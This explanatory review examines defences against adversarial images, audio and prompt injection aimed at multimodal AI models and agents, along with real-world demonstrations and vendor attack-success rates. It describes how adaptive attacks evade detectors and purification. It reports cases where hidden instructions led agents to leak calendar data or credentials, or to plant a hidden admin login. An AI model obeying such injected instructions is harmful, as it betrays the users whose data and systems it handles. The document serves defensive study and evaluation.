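In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for text models, adapting their attacks to each defence's design. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two of the defences change the prompt to emphasise the user's task. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but a search that took the defences into account succeeded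 more than 95% of the time.

### What an adaptive test requires

The tester has to act as an attacker who knows how the defence works and can spend a lot of computing time on beating it. Suppose a detector gives each input a suspicion score D. An attacker who wants the model to write the sentence y can look for the perturbation δ that minimises

−log p(y | x + δ, t) + λ · D(x + δ)

The first term makes the sentence more likely, the second keeps the suspicion score low, and λ sets their relative weight. If the defence alters the input instead of scoring it, the attacker includes that alteration in the calculation.

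A failed attack may only mean that the search for one was too weak, so Nasr and colleagues tested defences with several kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 people. They don't consider a defence robust if any of these methods beats it.

Even a test described as adaptive can be too weak. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier detector that compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. Its developers had tested it against attackers who partly knew how it worked, but other researchers later designed a better attack that fooled it every time.

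A low attack success rate also does not show that a defended model is still useful, because a model that cannot understand its input gives no harmful answers. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that added a constant to some of a speech model's internal values. The defence blocked many attacks, but it raised the model's word error rate when transcribing clear speech from 2.64% to 85.93%. A fair test therefore also measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, refusals of harmless requests, and the delay the defence adds.

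### Training an encoder on altered images

At each step of adversarial training, the developer computes a perturbation that fools the current model and then adjusts the weights so that it no longer does. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, because every step includes an attack.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, reduced the cost by training only the image encoder. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, the training objective is

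minimise over φ: Σ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The sum runs over the training images x, and the maximum is taken over all perturbations δ within the budget. The inner search finds the perturbation that moves an image's vector furthest from its original position, and the training moves the vector back towards that position. Since δ can be zero, unaltered images keep nearly the same vectors. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the language model. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP.

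Schlarmann and colleagues tested a defended image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 adaptively, computing new attack images against the defended model. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 to try to make the model write one of six chosen sentences, using 25 photographs per sentence. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with an encoder trained to resist changes of that size. Each search ran for 10,000 updates. A search of 500 updates was much less successful, so a shorter test would have been misleading.

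Zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, so the claim in the paper's summary that such attacks by third parties are "no longer possible" is too strong. Attacks that only make answers worse still worked. The table shows average scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary pictures | Altered, 2/255 | Altered, 4/255 |
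|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The defence kept the score from collapsing completely, but the attack still cut it by more than half. On questions about text in pictures, the encoder trained at 4/255 lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 27.6% even without an attack, and the attack reduced it further to 10.9%. An attacker would have trouble making this model give a chosen answer, such as recommending a taxi firm, but might still make it misread text, such as a timetable.

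The new encoder also helped against image jailbreaks. With an attack budget of 16/255, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with the new one. Without any attack, the model with the new encoder gave harmful answers to 13. At 64/255, the attack succeeded on 36 requests with the original encoder and 23 with the new one. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the protection, because researchers are still improving these attacks.

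This kind of training protects only against small perturbations. It shouldn't stop an instruction printed in a picture, because the encoder learns to give unaltered images the same vectors as before, including images with readable text.

Later work has looked for better ways to guide adversarial training. An older method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match altered images to a fixed list of class names, which made it worse at recognising other things. Schlarmann and colleagues avoided this by training without text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text again, but in a more informative form, and reports better robustness on classification tasks the encoder had not trained for. It also focuses on CLIP. The models in the 2024 tests were small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about what adversarial training would do for a current commercial model.

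### Cleaning the input

Purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the model receives the input. A product can blur or compress a picture, or add noise to it and have an image generator reconstruct a likely clean version. The noise obscures the perturbation while the main objects remain recognisable. But it can also obscure a digit in a timetable, and the generator may then fill in a plausible but wrong digit.

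An attacker can include the cleaning step when searching for a perturbation, as with other processing. If the step is random, they can compute a perturbation that works on average across many runs of it.

In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing about the defence helps an attacker against three simple ways of cleaning audio. The attack, AdvWave, adds a computed noise to the end of a forbidden spoken request. On LLaMA-Omni, an open model, it succeeded 78.1% of the time without a defence. Adding random noise, smoothing the waveform or lowering the sampling rate each reduced this to between 54% and 57%. When the researchers included the cleaning step in the search for the attack noise, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against all three. Including smoothing in the search even made the attack stronger, perhaps because the search had to find a more robust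 noise.

### A guarantee for very small changes

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change to a picture up to a certain size can alter the classifier's decision, whatever method the attacker uses. The defence classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. An attacker moves the picture by a distance d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Whatever direction they choose, the label's probability stays at or above

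Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority while this value is above one half, so the guaranteed radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. Changing all 150,528 values of the small timetable photograph by 8/255 moves it by about 12.2, 38 times as far. A radius of 0.32 would cover a change of only a fifth of a brightness step in every value, or a full step in about 4% of them. More noise would extend the guarantee, but reaching 12.2 at the same p would take noise with a standard deviation more than nine times the full brightness range, which would make any picture unrecognisable.

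The method is also slow because the classifier has to process many copies to estimate p. The estimate can be wrong, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a model that answers in sentences. Noisy copies of the timetable might produce "The next train is at 9:40", "9:40" and "You can catch the 9:40", and perhaps no wording would get a majority. A developer could instead take a vote on a fixed choice, such as whether each answer gives 9:40 as the time. The guarantee would then cover only the result of that vote. It would ensure only that the result stays the same for pictures close to this one, so if the model misreads the original timetable, smoothing can preserve the mistake.

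### Checking whether a transcript survives distortion

A computed perturbation is often more fragile than real speech, and WaveGuard uses this to detect attacks on speech recognisers. It transcribes a recording x, distorts it with a function g, and transcribes it again. If C is the recogniser, WaveGuard flags the recording when

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > threshold

Here d is the number of character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If the transcript of a clean recording changes from "turn on the light" to "turn on the lights", d is 1/18, or about 6%. If distortion destroys a hidden command and the original words reappear, most of the characters may change.

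Hussain and colleagues report that most of the distortions they tried reliably separated normal recordings from existing attacks. They then attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it worked. Simple compression and filtering were easier to bypass than two methods that reduce a recording to the features that matter to human hearing and rebuild the sound from them. To bypass these two methods, a perturbation has to survive in those features, which probably makes it harder to hide from a listener.

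These results date from 2021 and concern recognisers such as DeepSpeech. A recogniser should write nearly the same words both times, but an audio-language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so a difference between its two answers is weaker evidence of an attack. WaveGuard also did poorly against AudioHijack. WaveGuard's main drawback is delay, because the system has to process every recording at least twice.

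### Repairing the model's internal values

SPIRIT acts inside the model. Djanibekov and colleagues assumed that a perturbation works mainly through certain neurons, the individual units of the network. For each neuron, they measured the average difference between its values on the altered recording and on the clean one:

ΔA = (1/L) Σ |A(xₙ + δₙ) − A(xₙ)|

The sum runs over the L input positions. They then replaced the values of the most sensitive neurons with those from the clean recording.

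Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio gave safe responses to 20.5% of the attacks. SPIRIT raised this to as much as 99%. Replacing 5% of the values in the language model left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged, at 6.80 out of 10 compared with 6.77. The word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.64% to 3.15%.

But the safety and quality figures come from different versions of the defence. In the safety tests, the replacement values came from the clean original, which a real product wouldn't have. In the quality tests, they came from a version cleaned by noise-reduction software. With that software alone, the model responded safely 99.2% of the time, though answer quality fell to 6.28. SPIRIT might therefore also keep responses safe when it uses the noise-reduced version, but an attacker could then look for a perturbation that survives the noise reduction.

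Djanibekov and colleagues did not test SPIRIT against an adaptive attack, because they used recordings made for the undefended model. They argue that the attacker was strong because it had the model's weights. Their scoring program could also count a meaningless answer as safe. SPIRIT currently triples the computing needed per answer, and noise reduction adds more.

A newer method intervenes only when it detects a risk. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's middle layers often contain information about a request's danger even when the model answers it. The method measures this signal and, when it is high enough, switches on added components in later layers that make the model refuse. Across six audio-language models and three sets of jailbreaks, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose marginally. The abstract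 mentions no adaptive attack. An obvious one would be to search for a recording that keeps the risk signal low.

### A protective perturbation

ALMGuard uses the attacker's method to make a model refuse. Jin and colleagues computed one perturbation that makes a refusal more likely and added it to every recording's mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands over time.

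To limit interference with ordinary speech, Jin and colleagues perturbed only the 48 bands with the highest ratio of effect on refusals to effect on transcription. Perturbing all 128 bands raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.85% to 26.85%. With 48 bands, it rose to 8.70%, and the quality of answers fell from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. These scores reflect refusals of harmless requests only indirectly. The added delay is negligible.

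On average across four models, ALMGuard reduced AdvWave's success rate from 53.5% to 4.6%. It also reduced the success rate of a different computed sound, which Jin and colleagues hadn't used to develop the defence, from 29.3% to 1.9%. Attacks based on wording were harder to stop. Persuasive requests read aloud still succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 41.2% without the defence. Across all six attacks, the average success rate fell from 41.6% to 14.6%.

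ALMGuard was much less effective when the attacker knew about it. On LLaMA-Omni, it cut the success rate of the ordinary AdvWave attack from 78.1% to 2.9%. When Jin and colleagues included the protective perturbation in the attacker's search, the success rate was only 11.9% below the undefended rate, which means 66% if the reduction is in percentage points or 69% if it is relative. They call ALMGuard robust to adaptive attacks, and it did better than the other defences in this test, but an attack that succeeds about two times in three is still a serious threat.

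Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that ALMGuard should work on new attacks. With probability 1 − α, the average risk on new attacks exceeds the risk measured on n training examples by at most

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

For 150 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the formula assumes that new attacks are random draws from the same population as the training examples. An adaptive attacker looks for an input on which the defence fails, so the average is a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success. The formula also assumes that the perturbation was chosen independently of the examples, but Jin and colleagues used the examples to compute their perturbation.

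### Safety training and guard models

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests that come with images or sound, but the model may learn to refuse the examples it has seen and still comply with new versions. In the tests on Qwen2.5-Omni, training with pictures greatly reduced image jailbreaks but left video unprotected. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, including three that trained text models on examples of attacks, and none of the 12 withstood the new attacks.

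Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls an "alignment tax". Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, trained audio models to change how they represent requests internally, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.88% on average. But the method targets plain harmful questions, and Yang and colleagues caution that jailbreaks and computed audio may still get through.

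Defences developed for text models don't always work on audio. *SARSteer* reports that one such defence, shifting a model's activations towards refusal, fails on audio because the activations differ too much. It also found that defensive prompts make models refuse harmless speech, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' comparison of ten audio models.

A guard model is a separate model that checks the request, the answer or both. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a second vision-language model judges how harmful an answer is and helps to improve it. Checking the answer can catch forbidden text whether the request came in writing, in a picture or as speech. But the user has to wait for the check, and it wouldn't catch a false departure time such as "10:40", which contains nothing forbidden. If the model can use tools, the guard also has to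 check each command before the software carries it out.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guards for text models often rely on particular keywords instead of the meaning of a request. These guards become much less accurate when the keywords change, so an attacker who knows this can try to get past them by rephrasing the request.

Combining defences helps most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and a guard misses 20% of harmful answers. If these failures were independent, only 2% of harmful requests would get a harmful answer past the guard. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that defeat both, so multiplying the two rates can greatly understate the risk. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that combined attacks still succeed against commercial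 vision-language models with several layers of protection.

### How the defences compare

The rows below come from tests with different models, attacks and judges, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the results are attack success rates, first without the defence and then with it.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Result | Cost | Adaptive test? |
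|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CLIP encoder, trained at 4/255 | Images that force a chosen sentence, 4/255 | 100% to 0% | Average task score falls from 76.2 to 65.0 | Yes |
| Same encoder | Images that spoil answers, 4/255 | Average task score under attack rises from 1.0 to 26.3 | Same | Yes |
| Random noise added to audio | AdvWave on LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% to 54.8% | On Qwen2-Audio, word error rate rises from 6.85% to 12.14% | Yes, and the attack succeeded over 70% of the time |
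| Randomised smoothing of a classifier | Any change within the radius | Guaranteed radius of 0.32 for σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 | Many runs per picture, and less detail | Not needed within the radius |
| WaveGuard | Computed changes to speech | Reliable detection reported on older recognisers | At least two transcriptions per recording | Yes, and two kinds of distortion held up best |
| SPIRIT | Computed noise on Qwen2-Audio | Safe responses rise from 20.5% to as much as 99%, using clean originals | Three times the computing | No |
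| AEGIS | Three sets of audio jailbreaks | Unsafe answers fall from 17.9% to 0.4% | Marginal increase in refusals of harmless requests | None mentioned in the abstract |
| ALMGuard | Six audio jailbreaks on four models | 41.6% to 14.6% | On Qwen2-Audio, word error rate rises from 6.85% to 8.70% | Yes, and AdvWave succeeded 66% to 69% of the time on LLaMA-Omni |
| VoiceShield guard model | Audio jailbreaks on ten models | 24.5% to 16.5% | Refusals of harmless requests rise from 17.1% to 30.7% | No |
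| Defensive prompt | Same jailbreaks and models | 24.5% to 6.4% | Refusals of harmless requests rise from 17.1% to 46.1% | No |

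## What has happened outside the laboratory, and how do products limit the damage?

A successful attack on an open model shows what someone with the weights can do. A researcher's demonstration against a commercial product is stronger evidence of danger, especially if the vendor confirms the flaw, and an attack on a real victim is the strongest evidence.

### Demonstrations and confirmed flaws

The screen patches that made Llama agents run harmful programs show only that open models are vulnerable. But the image-scaling attack made Google's command-line assistant email a user's calendar data to the attacker, and AudioHijack worked on commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral.

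IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) describes another commercial demonstration, which the security company DeepKeep calls InkJect. A developer asks a model to build a feature and points it to a public code repository, where an attacker has left an image containing nearly invisible instructions. In one test, the developer wanted a basic information page for a website. The model also added an undisclosed login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site.

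DeepKeep reports that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible, and that distorting the text was enough to defeat filters based on text recognition. Success rates varied between models, but IT-Online gives no figures. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the problem.

A simpler demonstration needed no code. In Lupa.cz's *AI agent, který vás pomluví, a další, kteří kradou hesla*, the Czech entrepreneur Filip Kirschner uploads a photograph of himself on a beach to OpenAI's interface and asks what it shows. The model describes an empty beach because he has put faint text across his hat. Kirschner informally estimates that this works nine times in ten.

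Vendor confirmation is harder to find. Amazon confirmed an attack through sound when it gave a medium severity rating to the flaws that let an Echo obey commands played through its own speaker, although the devices are now old. DeepKeep disclosed InkJect to OpenAI and Anthropic, but IT-Online reports no reply from either. Trail of Bits published no vendor replies about the image-scaling attack.

The closest recent case uses a web page rather than an image. Harper's *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* describes a page that invites a browser agent to play a game in which wrong answers win. Once the agent accepts those rules, the page leads it to hand over the user's credentials. The security company LayerX made the attack work on several commercial products, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Chrome extension. When Harper wrote the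 article, only OpenAI had fixed the flaw. The fix implies that OpenAI accepted the problem as real, though it is weaker evidence than a published confirmation.

### What attackers have put on the web

People have started to plant instructions for AI agents on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google looked for known injection patterns in an archive of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, and that the security company Forcepoint separately searched for telltale phrases. Both found pranks and harmless guidance as well as attempts to manipulate search results, steal access keys or delete files.

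The most specific example contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full payment instructions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani argues that this level of detail shows its writer meant it for immediate use. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler, another security company, found sites trying to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

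Google's researchers were less alarmed. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, they say they mostly found individual site authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. They thought an instruction to delete all of a user's files was unlikely to succeed. They also saw malicious injections rise 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage doesn't show how many there were.

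These searches are good evidence that people are attempting injection through text. The published accounts of Google's and Forcepoint's findings do not identify anyone who lost money or data, and their examples contain no instructions hidden in images or sound. The searches were unlikely to find such instructions because they covered only known patterns in the text of web pages. Google also excluded social media, where an attacker could easily post an image with hidden instructions.

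### What the incident record counts

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is still in beta, automatically collects cases from media coverage. It labels a May 2026 entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, an "AI Incident" on the grounds that the harm is "realized or highly plausible". That label does not establish that any harm occurred, and the entry names no victim. The OECD marks both the entry's summary and the reasoning for the label as AI-generated.

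The entry describes work by researchers from China and Singapore. That matches AudioHijack, which CyberInsider attributes to Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore. The researchers hijacked models in laboratory tests, not in a real attack, so "hazard", the monitor's category for events that could lead to harm, would fit better. The entry's summary also mentions smart speakers, which the researchers didn't test, and calls the signals inaudible, although AudioHijack disguises its changes as room echo.

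The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach Government and Simulated Networks in UK and Canada* (2026) also counts both a breach of a simulated network and real disruption to Canadian government services as "incidents".

Voice-cloning fraud should be considered separately from attacks on voice assistants because it can deceive a person without involving an assistant or voice verifier. For example, a criminal might phone an employee using a clone of their manager's voice. A confirmed case of this kind shows that cloned speech can convince people, but not that it would unlock someone's smart speaker.

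None of the published accounts of InkJect, image scaling or AudioHijack names a real victim, but this is weak evidence that there are none. The developer in the InkJect test received the page they had asked for and had no obvious reason to look for a hidden login. If an intruder used that login months later, investigators might see only what looked like an ordinary administrator logging in, and they might no longer have the image. Suppose one victim in ten noticed an attack, and one in ten of those made the cause public. Each attack would then have a 1% chance of becoming known, and after 100 successful attacks there would still be a 37% chance that none were publicly known.

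There could also be few recorded attacks because few have happened. An attacker who can get what they want with an ordinary phishing email has little reason to hide a command in a picture.

### The rates companies publish

The most detailed figures on current products come from the companies that make them. Anthropic measured the rates below itself, all with the models' extended reasoning switched on, and published them in July 2026 in the Claude Opus 5 system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. In the computer-use tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the safeguard was a set of probes that check incoming material for injected instructions. In the browser tests, the attacker had ten attempts, and the safeguard was "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous commands.

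| Model and setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, browser | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
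| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks fooled Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in nearly a third of browser attempts, but almost none succeeded with auto mode on, so most of the protection for these two models came from the software around them. The probes alone helped Opus 4.8 much less in computer use. This suggests that checking outgoing commands matters, but the two tests differed in too many ways to be sure.

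The 0.54% attack success rate against Opus 5 in computer use amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them came from one scenario, where the attack must have worked about 7.5% of the time. An attacker who found a similar weakness in a real product could expect to succeed within a couple of dozen attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* generously interprets the absence of successful attacks in the browser tests. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic's attackers refined their attacks by interacting with models, but the system card doesn't describe any attacks designed specifically to get past both layers of auto mode. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

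These rates don't isolate attacks through images either, because the models in the browser tests encountered the malicious text in screenshots or by reading the page, and Anthropic doesn't report the two separately. The computer-use tests come closer, since the model works with a graphical interface, which seems harder to defend. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded on a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably the same size as the later one.

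According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), most of the weakness Claude Haiku 5.5 showed on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan was also in graphical computer use. Anthropic reports that, on the same benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark covers coding and other tools as well as screens, so these figures don't rank the models on visual attacks.

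Other companies have published less. According to VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3. A missing rate leaves outsiders unable to check a product's security, but it doesn't mean that the product is less secure. None of the tests in the comparison covers commands hidden in sound.

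Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but says that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least one situation. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Developers can also assume that some attacks will deceive the model and design the product to limit the damage. Suppose a traveller photographs a timetable and asks an assistant to put the last train in their calendar. Small print in the photo contains an instruction to text the traveller's phone number to a taxi firm, and the model follows it.

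The simplest control is to give the assistant few permissions. If it can add calendar entries during this task but can't send messages, the software rejects the command to text the taxi firm, even if the picture has caused the model to issue it. Anthropic's system card describes injection as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, so a developer might remove at least one of those abilities whenever the assistant handles material from a stranger.

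Permissions can be broader than they look. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Anthropic's advice to limit an agent's network access to the destinations it needs, because the model's behaviour is not a security control. But permission to connect covers everything the agent can do at that destination. An assistant allowed to use a calendar service to add a train could perhaps also use it to send the taxi firm an invitation containing the phone number. Forcepoint calls a summary-only browser assistant "low-risk", but the risk from a read-only agent depends on which web addresses it may open.

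The developer can also use separate models to read the photograph and to operate the tools. The first model has no tools and may return only a departure time and a station name. Ordinary software checks that the time is correctly formatted and that the station exists. The second model never receives the photograph and writes the calendar entry from these two values. The instruction about the taxi firm fits neither field, so it does not reach the second model. A false departure time would still pass the check if it were correctly formatted.

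Before adding the entry, the assistant can ask the traveller to confirm it. The software should write this question from the actual command, since a deceived model might describe the command misleadingly. If the screen shows "Last train, 22:40", the traveller can compare it with the timetable. Requests for confirmation stopped some of the AudioHijack attacks on Voxtral-Mini, while the image-scaling attack on Gemini CLI triggered no such request.

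Logs help developers investigate after something has gone wrong. A useful log contains the picture as the model received it, the command the model proposed, the software's decision and the traveller's reply. If the traveller misses the train, the developer can find out whether somebody had altered the picture or the model had simply misread it, and look for other users who sent the same picture. These logs contain private photographs and recordings, so the developer also has to protect them and eventually delete them.

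Companies have begun to automate some of these checks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, with Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic also released an open-source sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

### What the controls cost

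People who see confirmation requests all day stop reading them. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledges this problem and presents sandboxes partly as a way to ask less often. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request a year is malicious, its user will see about 7,300 harmless requests for each malicious one. If assistants asked only about payments, messages to strangers and other actions that are hard to undo, users would see fewer requests and find them easier to take seriously.

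Confirmation is more awkward in speech than on a screen. People don't want to confirm a request to turn on the kitchen light, though most would accept a short delay before a payment. A screen can show a recipient, an amount and an account number together for the user to skim, but reading them aloud takes several seconds, and they are easy to mishear.

A spoken "yes" is also weak protection, because an attacker who can play a hidden command to the microphone can try to play the answer the same way. Asking for confirmation on an unlocked phone would avoid this, but it removes much of the benefit of a voice assistant, especially for people who are driving or can't see a screen.

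Tight permissions remove functions that people want. An assistant that can only summarise emails is of little use to someone who wants help replying to them. Separation works well for a timetable, where the developer knows what kind of answer to expect, but badly for a worksheet that the user wants the assistant to follow, because the tool-using model then needs the instructions in the picture.

A classifier that checks commands spares the user most of the questions, but it can block legitimate work. Anthropic's results for auto mode don't include how often it wrongly stopped harmless actions, so a business can't tell from them how much useful work it would lose to get the zero in the browser tests.
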